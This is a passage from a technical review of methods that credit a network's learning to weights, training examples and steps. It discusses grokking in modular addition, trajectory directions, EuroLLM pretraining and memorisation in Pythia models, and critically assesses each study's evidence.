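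Some of the remaining errors were numerical, caused by evaluating the slope too few times between checkpoints. With all 50 modes and two evaluations, the reconstruction agreed with the trained model's choice in 77% of contexts. With eight evaluations and the complete weight changes, it agreed in 98%. Leaving out modes also caused errors. In a later analysis with 101 checkpoints, using 80 of the 100 modes with eight evaluations gave 64% agreement, compared with 97% for the complete weight changes.

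The directions with the most movement weren't always the ones with the most effect on the outputs. The five Pythia modes with the greatest effect gave an R² of 0.728, compared with 0.134 for the five with the most movement. This supports weighting movement by slopes, as credit does, although the advantage didn't consistently extend to choosing the right token.

Honarvar also tested whether learning depends on the modes, using a transformer with 13,472 parameters and a task called induction. In this task, a token from earlier in the sequence appears again, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. After training a model normally and finding its modes, Honarvar restarted it from the same initial weights and blocked the leading modes by removing the part of every gradient that lay along them. At step 7,000, accuracy on new sequences was 96% with normal training and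 30% with only the top mode blocked. Accuracy was 89% when the blocked mode was one along which the weights had moved a similar amount but with less effect on the outputs.

This is stronger causal evidence than POLCA's clusters provide, but it is about how the network learns, because the intervention blocked movement along a direction from the start of training and didn't remove anything from a finished network. Blocking five modes did less damage than blocking three, and the runs ended at step 10,000, so the blocked models might eventually have learned the task in another way.

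The modes also depend on how often checkpoints are saved. In another induction experiment, the five leading modes were computed from checkpoints 100 steps apart and again from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The spaces spanned by the two sets overlapped by only 0.53, where 1 would mean identical spaces. Oscillation is one possible cause. Suppose that at each step the weights move one unit back or forth across a valley in the loss and 0.1 units along its floor. If every step is saved, the squared movement across the valley is 100 times the squared movement along it, so the leading mode points across. If only every hundredth step is saved, the crossings cancel and the movement along the floor adds up to ten units, so the leading mode points along the valley.

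Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can also change the modes and POLCA's Hessian directions, even when the network's function stays the same.

Each induction model had only one skill to learn, so blocking a mode couldn't show whether that mode mattered for induction specifically or for training in general. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) trained transformers on three modular arithmetic tasks at once. Removing any one of the top three directions of the training trajectory ruined performance on all three tasks.

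## Modular addition: a test where the learned mechanism is known

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum, so with a divisor of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small transformers compute the answer, so they can compare the parts of a network that receive credit with a known mechanism.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The networks they trained without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions never generalised.

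### Addition on a circle

The network represents numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last weights use these two values to give each possible answer c an output proportional to

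cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is highest when c is the correct remainder, because adding or subtracting 113 turns the angle through whole circles. With a single value of k, the next-best answer would score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore adds up waves for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which peak together only at the correct answer.

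Ablations support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while keeping those five and deleting almost everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The last weights read from the MLP along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

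Each frequency involves many weights. Of the MLP's 512 units, 433 closely followed a single frequency, and 44 of those followed k = 14. If credit for individual weights reflects the mechanism, it should pick out groups like these.

The mechanism can differ between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, and that networks without attention use many more frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit of a two-layer network, and their random starting sizes and phases determine which one dominates. A frequency that starts with an advantage may need its weights to change less, so those weights could receive less credit than their final role would suggest.

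### Learning while the training loss is flat

Nanda and colleagues tracked the mechanism during training by deleting the five frequencies from the outputs and measuring the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the deletion raised the loss little, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, it raised the loss more and more, so the network's answers on the training pairs increasingly relied on the five frequencies. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during this period. The test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

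This is a problem for credit based on the training loss. That loss falls almost entirely during memorisation, so the credits for the period when the general mechanism forms must sum to roughly zero. Individual credits may still be large, because gradient steps that lower the loss can offset weight decay that raises it.

The problem can be more extreme. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, each network's training loss varied by less than 8% and every training answer stayed correct, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden units using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the hidden units already contained most of what the network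 needed. In a one-block transformer, the training loss even rose as accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%. The total credit for that period would be positive, which would wrongly imply that the weight changes had made the network worse. The optimiser in these experiments takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is flat. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

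Integrating the loss on unseen pairs, or the outputs, avoids this problem but can still date the learning too late. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted the phases of the waves in the weights of networks that had not generalised, and built idealised networks from them. The idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm "that was already there". Most of the credit for correct answers would probably go to the sharpening.

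### Dividing an output among weights, examples and steps

ExPLAIND, the method of Eichin and colleagues, applies the path integral to a network's outputs. Let f(x; θ) be one output for the input x. Its change over a single training step is

f(x; θₛ₊₁) − f(x; θₛ) = ḡₛ(x) · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

where ḡₛ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θₛ + t(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) dt is the average slope of the output along the straight segment between the two settings.

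The next task is to find out what caused the step. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, moves the weights by

θₛ₊₁ − θₛ = −αₛ m/(√v + ε) − αₛλθₛ

Here αₛ is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay strength, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors m and v are running averages of the gradients and squared gradients, corrected for having started at zero.

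The average m is a weighted sum of all the batch gradients so far, and each batch gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for its examples. Grouping the terms by example gives

θₛ₊₁ − θₛ = −Σₖ uₛ(k) − αₛλθₛ

where uₛ(k) collects everything that training example k has contributed to this step, including what remains in the average from earlier batches. Substituting this into the first equation and adding up all the steps gives the theorem:

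f(x; θ_N) = f(x; θ₀) − Σₛ Σₖ ḡₛ(x) · uₛ(k) − Σₛ ḡₛ(x) · αₛλθₛ

Each dot product is a sum over parameters, so every combination of a parameter, a training example and a step gets its own score. Suppose one weight moves by +0.03 in a step. Example A pushed it by +0.05, example B by −0.01 and weight decay by −0.01. If the average slope of the output is 2, the output rises by 0.06, which divides into +0.10, −0.02 and −0.02. (The scores in the paper have the opposite sign, because the theorem subtracts them.)

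Bell and colleagues derived a similar result for plain gradient descent in 2023. An example has a large influence on x if it caused large updates to weights that the output for x is sensitive to.

LCA treats each parameter's movement as a whole. ExPLAIND divides that movement among the training examples that caused it and separates out the effect of weight decay. ExPLAIND explains the model's output, but the chain rule extends it to the loss. Adding up a parameter's scores over all examples, plus its weight decay term, gives the credit LCA would assign if it were applied to the output instead of the loss. The result therefore still depends on the training path and the choice of axes.

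Every example affects the optimiser's v, but the theorem divides credit among examples using the values v had in the actual run. An example's score therefore doesn't predict what would have happened without it, since leaving it out would have changed v and the whole path. When Eichin and colleagues retrained a cat and dog classifier on random halves of its data, the outputs predicted from the scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the real ones. Two established methods did no better, with correlations of 0.05 each.

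### Checking the sum

To check the theorem numerically, Eichin and colleagues rebuilt each trained network's predictions from the scores. They approximated the integral in each step with 10 or 100 points. The table shows how often the rebuilt predictions gave the same answer as the network.

| Network | Task | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 100% |
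| Transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

For modular addition, using ten gradients per step gave a different answer from the network's in a quarter of cases, although ten would be enough for many purposes and LCA usually began with three. The slopes must change a great deal within single steps, or small errors must build up over the 1,939 steps of training. As with LCA, errors in individual scores could still cancel each other out unnoticed.

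This accuracy requires a lot of computation. Computing the scores for the image and arithmetic networks took about 20 hours on a high-end GPU, while training them took less than five hours on part of an older GPU. A researcher who needs only the scores for parameters can avoid much of this computation by summing the gradients over the examples first.

### What the scores showed

The transformer had one attention layer and an MLP with two linear layers. It trained on 4,000 sums with a weight decay of 4, four times as strong as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. It had memorised nearly all its training sums by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939.

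For each layer at each step, Eichin and colleagues added up the scores separately for every test input and output, took the absolute value of each sum, and added the results. The total measures how much the layer's movement changed the outputs, whether or not those changes brought them closer to the right answer. A layer that swings back and forth therefore gets a high total, even though its effects largely cancel.

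By this measure, the output layer (which the paper calls the decoder) mattered most during memorisation. The influence of the attention and linear layers peaked next, and then the output layer's influence peaked again. The embedding began to matter only when the general mechanism was forming, and its influence kept rising slightly while that of the other layers fell. In the last phase, weight decay became more influential relative to the training examples, acting mainly through the embedding and output layers.

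The researchers concluded that the middle layers first learn a useful representation of the two numbers, and that the embedding and output layers then align with it. This adds detail to the last phase in Nanda and colleagues' account, in which weight decay removes the memorised solution.

After memorisation, the scores for training examples also developed a cyclic pattern, in which an example's influence on a test sum depended on how far apart their answers were around the circle of remainders. This fits the known mechanism but doesn't identify it, because any network that solves the task has to treat sums with the same remainder alike. Recovering the frequencies the network uses would be a closer match.

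### Tests of layers and tests of weights

Eichin and colleagues tested the conclusion about layers with transplant experiments. They copied the attention layer and first linear layer from the trained network into a new one, initialised everything else randomly, and trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without the usual period of memorisation. Layers taken from step 1,539, before the end of training, also led to rapid generalisation, but final accuracy was slightly lower.

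This is causal evidence that the transplanted layers contained something useful, but the attention layer alone had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the first linear layer was essential to the representation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had already built new networks around either the embedding or the transformer layers of networks that had grokked, so reusing trained parts isn't specific to the layers the scores picked out.

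The size of the transplanted weights could also have helped. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that a network with large starting weights fits its training data quickly but generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights. In trained layers, the weights have already shrunk. Shuffling the weights before transplanting them would keep their sizes but destroy the learned structure, which would separate the two explanations.

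The task also doesn't require a trained attention layer. Zhong and Andreas's networks solved modular addition with all their inner layers frozen at random values. The transplant shows only that trained attention makes learning much faster in this small network.

In a second test, the researchers put layers from the finished network into earlier checkpoints, without further training. Swapping in the embedding, the second linear layer and the output layer together raised accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations lowered it. This is better evidence for the alignment of the outer layers, because the earlier checkpoint's attention and first linear layer could not adapt to the swapped-in layers.

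None of these experiments tested individual weights. The earlier pruning experiment did, but on a handwritten-digit classifier whose mechanism isn't known. Eichin and colleagues kept between 1% and 30% of its weights and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer unpruned. The pruned network's outputs stayed closer to the original's than those of a network pruned by the standard method. This comparison favours the scores, because the standard method retrains the network, which moves its outputs away from the original ones.

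The network had also trained for only 20 steps, one pass through 5,120 images in batches of 256. A score measures the effect of moving a weight from its starting value, but setting the weight to zero removes the starting value as well. Resetting the weight to its starting value would be a closer test.

The pruning results support using the scores to choose a set of important weights in that network, but they can't show that the highest-scoring weights in the arithmetic transformer carry out addition. To test that, a researcher could keep only those weights and see whether the network's key frequencies survive, or remove the highest-scoring weights for one frequency and check whether the other frequencies still work. Eichin and colleagues warn that treating the scores as causal could lead to wrong conclusions.

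### Rebuilding a network from a few directions

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) studied the directions in which all the weights move together. Xu trained two-layer transformers on sums, products and similar tasks modulo 97, and found that a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in the path of the attention weights.

Such figures are less remarkable than they sound, because random walks produce high figures too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions has about 60% of its variance along one direction and 80% along two. Xu's figures were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of a random walk. But if the walk also drifts steadily one way, the first direction aligns with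 the drift and accounts for more of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the training of two image classifiers resembled a walk with drift, so a walk with drift is the fairer comparison.

A concentrated path also doesn't show that a network has learned the algorithm. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports that, among networks trained on three tasks at once, those that grokked had 50–55% of their path's variance along the first direction, while those trained without weight decay, which never generalised, had 70–80%.

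*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* tested whether a few directions are enough to rebuild the trained network. Xu trained 15 transformers of three sizes, each on addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97. The method takes the total change in the weights during training, keeps only the part along the leading directions of the path, and adds it to the starting weights. Two to six directions restored at least 95% of the trained network's accuracy on every task. Tests that rebuilt only the inner layers kept the trained embeddings and output layers, so the few directions didn't have to supply everything the network had learned.

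One direction is always enough if we can choose it freely, because the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones leads to the trained network. The experiment shows that this line lies almost entirely within the few directions along which the weights moved most. This result describes the shape of the path, but it doesn't mean that the skill has only a few parts. Each direction also specifies a change for every weight in the network.

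Choosing individual weights by how far they moved worked badly. In the networks trained on two tasks, Xu kept the larger half of the weight changes and reset the other weights to their starting values. The kept changes made up 99.3% of the total squared movement, yet accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy began to recover only when Xu kept 80% of the changes. Weights that hardly move can be essential as a group, so a short list of the weights that moved most would miss much of the mechanism. Credit might do better because it also takes the slopes into account, but these experiments didn't test that.

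### Removing directions

Removing any one of the first three directions ruined performance on all three tasks, so Xu concludes that these directions capture structure the tasks share rather than separate skills.

The removal test is less specific than it appears, because almost any weight change of this size might ruin the network. In the two-task networks, scaling the total weight change up or down by 5% reduced accuracy to chance. Removing a leading direction probably moves the weights further than that.

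Weight decay may explain this. The smallest network took about 25,000 steps to grok at the strongest setting, by which time weight decay alone would have shrunk its starting weights to less than a billionth of their original size. The total change therefore includes erasing the random starting weights as well as building the new ones. Removing a direction from that change puts some of the random weights back into layers that all three tasks use. A useful control would be to move the trained weights the same distance in a random direction and see whether accuracy falls as far.

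Xu also found directions that did separate the tasks. For each task, Xu identified the directions in which the gradients of that task's loss varied most, and removed ten of them from the trained weights. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and kept accuracy on the other two tasks within 1% of the original. Removing the directions for both addition and multiplication left accuracy on x² + y² intact.

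The paper describes this as separation in the network's activations, but the test it describes changes the weights. Some of the separation probably comes from the output layers, since each task has its own. Xu gives a lower but still considerable range for separation inside the shared layers, equivalent to a task losing about 5 to 16 times as much accuracy as the others lose on average. Directions based on each task's slopes can therefore separate the skills even though the directions of greatest movement don't, which is a reason to compute credit separately for each task.

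### Blocking movement during training

Two further experiments changed the gradients during training instead of editing the finished network. In the single-task networks, Xu kept only the part of each gradient along 16 leading directions from step 500 onward, and none of the 12 runs generalised. Reducing the rest of the gradient by 75%, instead of removing it, delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps.

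The intervention kept movement along the leading directions and blocked all other movement, so the networks' failure to learn shows that learning needs movement outside those directions. It isn't evidence that grokking requires movement along them, as Xu takes it to be. The failure also isn't surprising, because the 16 directions came only from the attention weights, two for each of the eight attention matrices, and keeping only those directions removed the gradients for the embeddings, the MLPs and the output layer.

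As a control, Xu used 16 random directions. Full restriction again prevented grokking, but partial reduction changed its timing by less than 50 steps. The optimiser could explain why partial reduction had so little effect. A random set of 16 directions contains almost none of a gradient with 290,000 entries, so reducing the rest shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW largely cancels such a change because it divides by the recent size of the gradients.

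In the multi-task networks, Xu removed smaller fractions of the gradient outside the leading directions and reported a sharp limit at about 10%. With two tasks, removing 7% delayed grokking from about step 14,000 to step 42,600. Removing 10%, 15% or 25% prevented it within the 50,000 steps allowed, but with 50% removed the network grokked at about step 37,000. The failures may be delays that ran past the end of the experiment. Xu also tried each fraction with only one random seed, and in the ordinary three-task runs at the same weight decay, addition generalised anywhere from step 13,900 to step 30,500, depending on the seed.

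## Pretraining language models: layers over time and memorised text

Eichin and colleagues could rebuild the arithmetic transformer's predictions because they had its weights from all 1,939 training steps. A large language model goes through hundreds of thousands of steps in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers rarely keep more than a few hundred checkpoints from this stage, so most of the training path is missing.

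### One simulated update per checkpoint

To apply ExPLAIND to such a model, researchers run one new training step from each checkpoint. They draw a batch of text, compute its gradient and work out how AdamW would change the weights. They then integrate the gradient of a test loss along the short straight segment from the checkpoint to the updated weights, which gives every parameter a credit for that step. Finally, they record the credits and discard the updated weights.

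This procedure samples the path instead of integrating along all of it. Each simulated step starts from a point that the model passed through, but the optimiser usually took a different step from there, and the procedure leaves out the thousands of steps before the next checkpoint. The credits therefore add up to the change in loss over the simulated steps, not over pretraining. Honarvar's method instead uses straight lines between checkpoints, which cover the whole change in the weights but don't follow the optimiser's route.

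Momentum causes a further difficulty because it spreads the effect of a batch's gradient over many steps. At a common setting, only a tenth of the gradient takes effect in the batch's own step, so a simulated step misses the other nine tenths. If the developers saved the optimiser's average of earlier gradients, researchers can compute the credit for that average, but they can't divide it among the examples that produced it. Eichin and colleagues suggest multiplying a batch's credit, by ten in this case, to allow for its later effects. This assumes that the slopes stay the same over those steps.

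They also tested how many steps they could leave out, using a small digit classifier that trained for 100 steps. They ranked the steps by how much each one changed the loss on held-out images. When they kept only the top 60%, the rebuilt predictions stayed close to the network's own. This is little reassurance for language models, whose checkpoints may cover one step in several thousand and aren't chosen for their importance.

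### EuroLLM: from MLPs to attention

The first large model they examined in this way was EuroLLM-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. At each of 37 checkpoints from the first phase of training, they simulated an update on 3,072 passages of 4,096 tokens, drawn from 35 languages in the same mixture as the original batches. They then divided the resulting change in loss on a separate batch among the model's weights. With 100 gradients per step, each checkpoint took about 15 minutes on a high-end GPU.

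The simulated batches changed the loss by an average of −0.000605, and the credits reproduced this with an average error of less than a hundredth of one percent. The arithmetic within each step is therefore very accurate, but a rough calculation suggests that the 37 steps don't represent the rest of training. At 12.6 million tokens per batch, EuroLLM needed about 300,000 updates. If each had lowered the loss per token by 0.0006, the total fall would have been about 180 nats. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.5 nats, so the real updates must have made much less net progress. One possible reason is that the stored gradients, which get separate credits, partly undo the reduction from a new batch.

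Until about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came from the MLP layers, first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the attention layers contributed more, and credit moved towards the middle and lower layers. The embeddings received little credit in either phase.

As in the models that Vázquez and colleagues studied, the size of the MLPs may help explain why they led at first. It can't explain the shift, because the number of weights stayed the same. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first built representations of the text and later learned to combine information from across the context. They didn't alter EuroLLM's weights to test this.

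Weight decay acting through the output embeddings lowered the loss before step 60,000 and raised it afterwards. The credit for the stored gradients kept changing sign between checkpoints, which the researchers connect with the oscillations seen at the edge of stability. But the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, so they can't trace oscillations that last only a few steps.

### Gains and losses that cancel

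The loss in these calculations is an average over many tokens, and an update that improves the model's predictions for some tokens usually worsens them for others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much these effects cancel out.

They trained six language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. In each, the loss fell quickly at first, then its decline slowed abruptly between steps 4,600 and 6,000. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines joined by a bend. The researchers call this loss deceleration and found the same shape in the loss curves of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

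Let Δℓᵢ be the change in the loss on token i over some stretch of training. The measure of cancellation is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 when the loss on every token moves in the same direction, and 1 when the increases and decreases cancel completely. If the loss on one token falls by 3 and the loss on another rises by 1, D is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The absolute change in the average loss is M(1 − D), where M is the average absolute change per token.

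During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would have cut progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the fraction of the changes left after cancellation fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning, because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

The formula is an identity, so it divides the slowdown into two parts without establishing what caused it. Cancellation must also increase as training approaches any minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero even if the gradients for single tokens aren't. But the researchers traced the cancellation to opposing gradients. After the slowdown, the change in each token's loss over one step closely matched the prediction from its slope, and the gradients of different tokens opposed each other on most weights. The loss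 also became less sharply curved along the updates, which is evidence against overshooting as the explanation. Larger models had more weights on which the tokens' gradients partly agreed, and their loss fell faster after the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues suggest that new training methods could reduce the cancellation directly, but they didn't test one.

Their main measurements compare step t with step 2t, so the intervals grow longer during training. Over a single step, cancellation on held-out text nearly reached its maximum well before the slowdown. EuroLLM's credits also come from single steps and held-out text, so they are probably the small amounts left after much larger gains and losses on individual tokens cancel. Researchers have to compute separate credits for different kinds of text to see effects that cancel in the average.

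### Copying before translating

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, did this for two competing behaviours. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 500 updates. The training data contained no deliberately paired translations. To test the model, they showed it five words with their translations and asked it to translate a sixth.

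Between 7 and 15 billion tokens into training, up to 56% of the model's answers repeated either the word it was supposed to translate or an answer from the examples. Around 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that had no tokens in common with their translations. By the end, at 37 billion tokens, it translated 32.1% of the words correctly.

To find the weights responsible for copying, the researchers added short sentences and their translations to the simulated batches. For a set of difficult words, they computed two credits for every weight, one with the correct translation as the target and one with the original word. Subtracting the translation credit from the copying credit gives a negative score to weights whose movement favoured copying. In a check on 200 predictions at 50 checkpoints, the credits added up to the change in loss with an average error below 1%.

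During the copying phase, the value projections in the first three layers had the most negative scores. These matrices determine what information attention carries from one position to another. Halving their weights in the final model cut the number of exact copies from 2,203 to 964. Translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words for which some copying gives the right answer. Doubling the weights almost tripled the amount of copying. This is good causal evidence that these matrices affect copying. Halving other matrices in the same layers would help show how specific the effect is.

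The scores were less reliable for the later phase. They identified weights that mattered for copying, but their sign didn't predict what those weights did. Six matrices in layers 6 to 9 had the most positive scores, which suggested that they suppressed copying. If so, halving them should have increased copying and doubling them should have reduced it. Instead, both changes made the model repeat more answers from the examples. In the second half of training, doubling them also made the model copy the original word more often, but halving them had little effect on this. Körner and colleagues conclude that these matrices mainly control where the model copies from.

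The scores also describe what would have happened if the model had trained on translated sentences at each checkpoint. In the real training data, the researchers found matching translations for fewer than 2% of sentences for any pair of languages. When they computed the scores from real batches instead, the influence of attention began to rise relative to that of the MLPs at about 5 billion tokens. EuroLLM showed a similar shift, but only after about 750 billion tokens, so the two are unlikely to be the same event. If EuroLLM's checkpoints were evenly spaced, they were about 100 billion tokens apart, too far to show a change as early as 5 billion.

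Körner and colleagues found that part of the model learned to translate earlier than its answers suggested. They combined the middle layers from a checkpoint halfway through training with the outer layers of the final model. Without further training, this combination reached 90% of the final model's accuracy, well above the checkpoint's own accuracy. As in modular addition, credit based on the model's current answers could therefore date this learning too late.

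### Four groups of text

Language models can also reproduce passages of their training data word for word. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used simulated updates to study how this ability develops in six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models' training data and checkpoints are public.

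They counted a sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, produced the following 32 exactly. For each model, they sampled 32 sequences in each of four groups. Two groups contain memorised sequences, which are called "recited" if they occur more than five times in the training data and "recollected" otherwise. The other two are control groups of frequent and rare sequences that the model can't reproduce.

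Between 10% and 20% of the sequences that an earlier study listed as memorised failed the test when the researchers repeated it. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, because only a small fraction of the tokens came out differently and a single wrong token is enough to fail.

At each of 33 checkpoints, the researchers simulated an update on a batch of 1,024 passages plus the sampled sequences. None of the checkpoints except the last had been trained on these passages. Pythia's developers didn't release the optimiser state, so the simulated updates leave out momentum. The simulation also needs an estimate of v, AdamW's running average of squared gradients. Squaring the gradients of single passages would overestimate v, because averaging over a full batch removes much of the noise. The researchers therefore used 256 other passages to estimate each weight's mean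 gradient and its variance between passages, then added the squared mean to 1/1,024 of the variance. They expect this to cause an error of about 4% in the update, or up to 10% if extreme gradients are common.

### Sensitivity, size and alignment

The study's main addition to ExPLAIND is to split each influence on a sequence's loss into three factors:

influence = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Φ is the average gradient of the sequence's loss along the simulated step. Its length is the sequence's sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. The vector u is the part of the update due to one source, such as the sequence itself, the other training data or weight decay, and its length is the size of that part. The cosine is their alignment, which is positive if that part of the update lowers the sequence's loss, zero if it has no effect and negative if it raises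 the loss. With a sensitivity of 5, a size of 0.02 and an alignment of 0.3, the influence is −0.03.

Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, but alignment differed among the groups. The table gives approximate values for Pythia-1B through most of training.

| Group | Memorised | Occurrences | Alignment with own update | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
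| Recited | Yes | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative |
| Recollected | Yes | Up to 5 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| Frequent controls | No | More than 5 | 0.18 | Near zero |
| Rare controls | No | Up to 5 | 0.18 | Near zero |

Eichin and colleagues interpret alignment with a sequence's own update as a tendency to move towards a memorised solution. But under plain gradient descent with small steps, this alignment would be 1 for every sequence, because the update would point directly against the sequence's gradient. It is lower here mainly because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by √v. Suppose a sequence has a gradient of 1 on two weights, and √v is 1 for one and 0.1 for the other. The update then moves them in the ratio 1 to 10, and the alignment is 0.77. The measure therefore largely reflects how evenly AdamW scales a sequence's gradient across the weights it acts on. This evenness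 differed between memorised text and the controls, for reasons that are still unclear.

Memorised sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, which also contributed most to their alignment. The MLPs contributed about twice as much alignment for memorised sequences as for the controls.

### Why repeated text needs repetition

Eichin and colleagues base their explanation of repetition on the last column of the table. From about step 256, updates from other training data tended to raise the loss on recited sequences, mainly through the first four layers, and weight decay did the same. They conclude that the model keeps forgetting these sequences and has to be trained on them again to recover them. Recollected sequences need little repetition because other updates barely affect them.

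This account fits the measurements, but the way the groups were formed could produce the same pattern. The recollected group contains only sequences that the final model can reproduce, so it excludes any rare sequence that later training overwrote. For recited text, repetition may cause the conflict as well as counteract it. If repeated exposure pushes the loss on a passage far below what general knowledge of English would give, other updates will tend to raise it again. Removing the repeated passages partway through training and measuring how quickly the model forgets them would test the explanation directly.

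The Pythia alignments include only the current gradient and leave out the momentum term. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, the gradients stored in that term caused the forgetting, so the alignments could miss much of the forgetting in Pythia or attribute it to the wrong source.

In larger models, other updates raised the loss on recited sequences less. In the largest ones, weight decay even slightly helped preserve memorised text. This could help explain why larger models memorise more.

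### Predicting memorisation early

The model begins learning a memorised sequence before it can reproduce it exactly. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations, nearly twice the share for the controls. Eichin and colleagues tested whether the loss and the new measurements at a single checkpoint could identify the sequences that the final model would reproduce. They fitted a simple linear classifier to 128 sequences, always testing it on sequences left out of the fit.

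| Information at step 10,000 | Accuracy, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, update size and alignments | 75.0% |
| Loss alone | 84.4% |
| Both | 90.6% |

On their own, the new measurements classified sequences less well than the loss did, but combining them with the loss improved the results. For Pythia-1B, the combination classified eight more sequences correctly than the loss alone. The gain was larger for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, from 77.3% to 88.3%, because big models also have a low loss on much of the text they don't memorise.

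Some of the accuracy may come from the kind of text in each group. Up to step 256, when the model had learned very little, every version of the classifier already scored between 67% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the test sequences were memorised, a far higher share than in ordinary training data, so a detector used in practice would produce many more false alarms. The researchers present the classifier as a check on their explanation. Computing these measurements for the whole dataset would be infeasible.

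### Zeroing the credited weights

The strongest test of localisation in these studies is an ablation by Eichin and colleagues. For every weight, they added up the influence that each of the 64 memorised sequences had on its own loss, over all checkpoints up to a chosen step. In the final model, they then zeroed the weights with the most helpful totals and counted how many of the sequences it could still reproduce.

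The first attempt failed because the input embeddings dominated the ranking, and zeroing them raised the loss on the control sequences as quickly as it stopped recall. The model needs these highly credited weights for almost everything, so removing them can't separate recall from general ability. The researchers call the embeddings' influence an artefact of training, but the ablation doesn't rule out that the embeddings also hold information about memorised text.

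The method worked much better with the embeddings excluded. In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.02% of the eligible weights, chosen by their influences over the first 2,000 steps, brought exact recall close to zero. With influences from later in training, 0.002% was enough. The paper gives these amounts as 0.0002 and 0.00002 and labels them "top-K%", but its descriptions of the ablated weights show that they are fractions, not percentages. In a model with a billion parameters, they correspond to at most about 200,000 and 20,000 weights. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1 nats. Results were similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

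Changing a tiny set of credited weights removed the behaviour, which is much better evidence than a pattern in the scores. But exact recall is easy to break. If an ablation left each token with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the model would reproduce all 32 tokens only about 3% of the time. Moderate damage can therefore reduce exact recall to zero, while the controls' average loss changes gradually. The researchers also used random sets of weights as a baseline, but a harder comparison would use the weights with the most credit for the control sequences.

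The early success of the ranking also suggests that these weights are more likely to help the model recall many passages than to store the passages themselves. By step 2,000, the model had completed less than 2% of its training, so it had probably not yet seen most of the sequences that occur five times or fewer. Influences from that period come from simulated exposure and can't be traces of text the model hadn't seen.

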